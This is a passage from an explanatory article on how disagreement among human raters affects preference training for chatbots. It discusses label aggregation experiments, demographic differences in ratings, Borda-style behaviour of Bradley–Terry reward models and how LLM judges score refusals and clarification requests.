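| One random rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus | −0.039 | About 260 |

The last column is only a rough guide to the amount of training data, because DPO trains on pairs of responses and Ali and colleagues don't report how many pairs each set produced. The figure for full consensus is based on the assumption that raters agreed on 15% of items, as they did across the five dimensions.

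Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, even though it removes all the disagreement within an item, and this doesn't fit their explanation well.

The random ratings support the same conclusion. This unaggregated sample of about a third of the full set did much worse than the full set. The two best methods both use every rater's judgement, so the benefit probably comes from having more human judgement behind the training data, whether or not the data still show the disagreement.

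Majority voting did poorly here because ties were common. Three people who choose from five scores often give three different answers, and two people who differ always tie. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, so a "majority" label was often just one person's rating. Most preference labels wouldn't have this problem, because three annotators who must choose between A and B always produce a majority.

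Requiring full consensus left so little data that the result can't show whether items that raters agree on make better training examples. A fair test would give every method the same number of training pairs and use another measure of success besides toxicity. Low toxicity is a sensible goal, but it doesn't show that a model reflects its raters, some of whom saw nothing toxic in responses that others found offensive.

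The same problem affects the team's comparison of rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the two-point scale. The two-point version dropped all neutral ratings, so it again had less data.

### Differences between groups

Some of the disagreement was related to raters' demographics. Ali and colleagues found that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. The paper sometimes presents these figures as percentage differences in the ratings, which overstates the differences.

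The team made 70 such comparisons across the five dimensions, and seven were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, though several of the seven had p-values far below 5%.

Models trained on different groups' labels also behaved differently. Those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberal rather than conservative ratings, and 0.046 higher after training on White rather than Black participants' ratings. But GPT-4o-mini scored all the models using one definition of emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' views than to others'.

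People in the same group still disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group the team examined, so separate models for men and women would each still be trained on labels that often conflict. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe grouping annotators by their preference patterns instead and training a reward model for each cluster. A developer can then show users several answers, or choose the model that best fits a user's stated preferences. Either method needs several labels from each annotator, linked by an identifier. Matching models to users risks narrowing the information people see and reinforcing their existing views.

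### Pooling labels is a vote

A project that trains one reward model on labels from people with different preferences has to resolve their disagreements by some rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, can identify that rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the average share of people who prefer a response to another chosen at random.

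Suppose five people compare three wedding toasts. A is risqué, B is warm and C is formal. Three people rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A:

| Toast | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Toast B gets the highest Borda score, although three of the five people prefer A to B. This happens because two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

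If the project takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A wins both its comparisons and ranks first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise majority votes they win. Aggregating the labels before training therefore changes the winner, even though no annotator has made a mistake.

The choice of responses also affects the result. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two and scores higher. Adding C, a toast that nobody ranks first, puts B ahead, and near-copies of C would increase B's lead. A chatbot that often produces variations on one answer can therefore affect how other answers rank. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

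The result assumes that the true share of preferences is known for every pair and that each response can have any score. But real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, and a reward model uses the same parameters for every response. Researchers have proved that these shared parameters can lead some reward models to score one response above another that every annotator prefers, which violates even the simplest voting guarantee.

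The comparison with Borda is still useful because it shows that choosing how to aggregate labels involves a value judgement, even though it looks like a technical step. Borda rewards broad acceptability, which suits a general assistant but can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. Majority voting isn't neutral either, and collecting more labels won't settle which method is fairer.

### One default answer

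A chatbot still needs a default behavior when users disagree. A company can reasonably decide that its chatbot should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, or decline whenever a substantial group of users would find an answer unsafe. The guideline should then state that policy, and annotators should apply it even when they would have chosen differently. Labels that record people's own preferences are still useful for estimating how many users the policy will disappoint.

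Soft labels don't remove the need for this decision, because later training can turn a slight majority into near certainty. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of A over B by *e*<sup>β*d*</sup>, where β sets how strongly training favors higher reward. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the reward model has learned a gap *d* of 0.41 from the 3–2 split. The trained chatbot then gives A 60% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 10.

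Evaluations can also penalize a model for a deliberate default, such as refusing or asking for clarification. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed (73.1%). When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. The team also used one of its models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. In six cases a chatbot asked for clarification about an ambiguous request, and it lost five. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. A company could also use these prompts to test separately whether its model follows company policy.

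Keeping every label also keeps careless mistakes, which a soft label does not distinguish from real differences in taste. When some annotators miss an error on a factual question, a reward model trained on soft labels fits their labels as if they reflected a minority opinion.

The "all ratings" set in Ali and colleagues' experiment excluded the about 25% of recruits who failed attention checks, finished in under five minutes or gave the same rating on every dimension. The results therefore support keeping disagreement among people who have passed a quality check, but they don't show what happens when a project keeps every label it receives.
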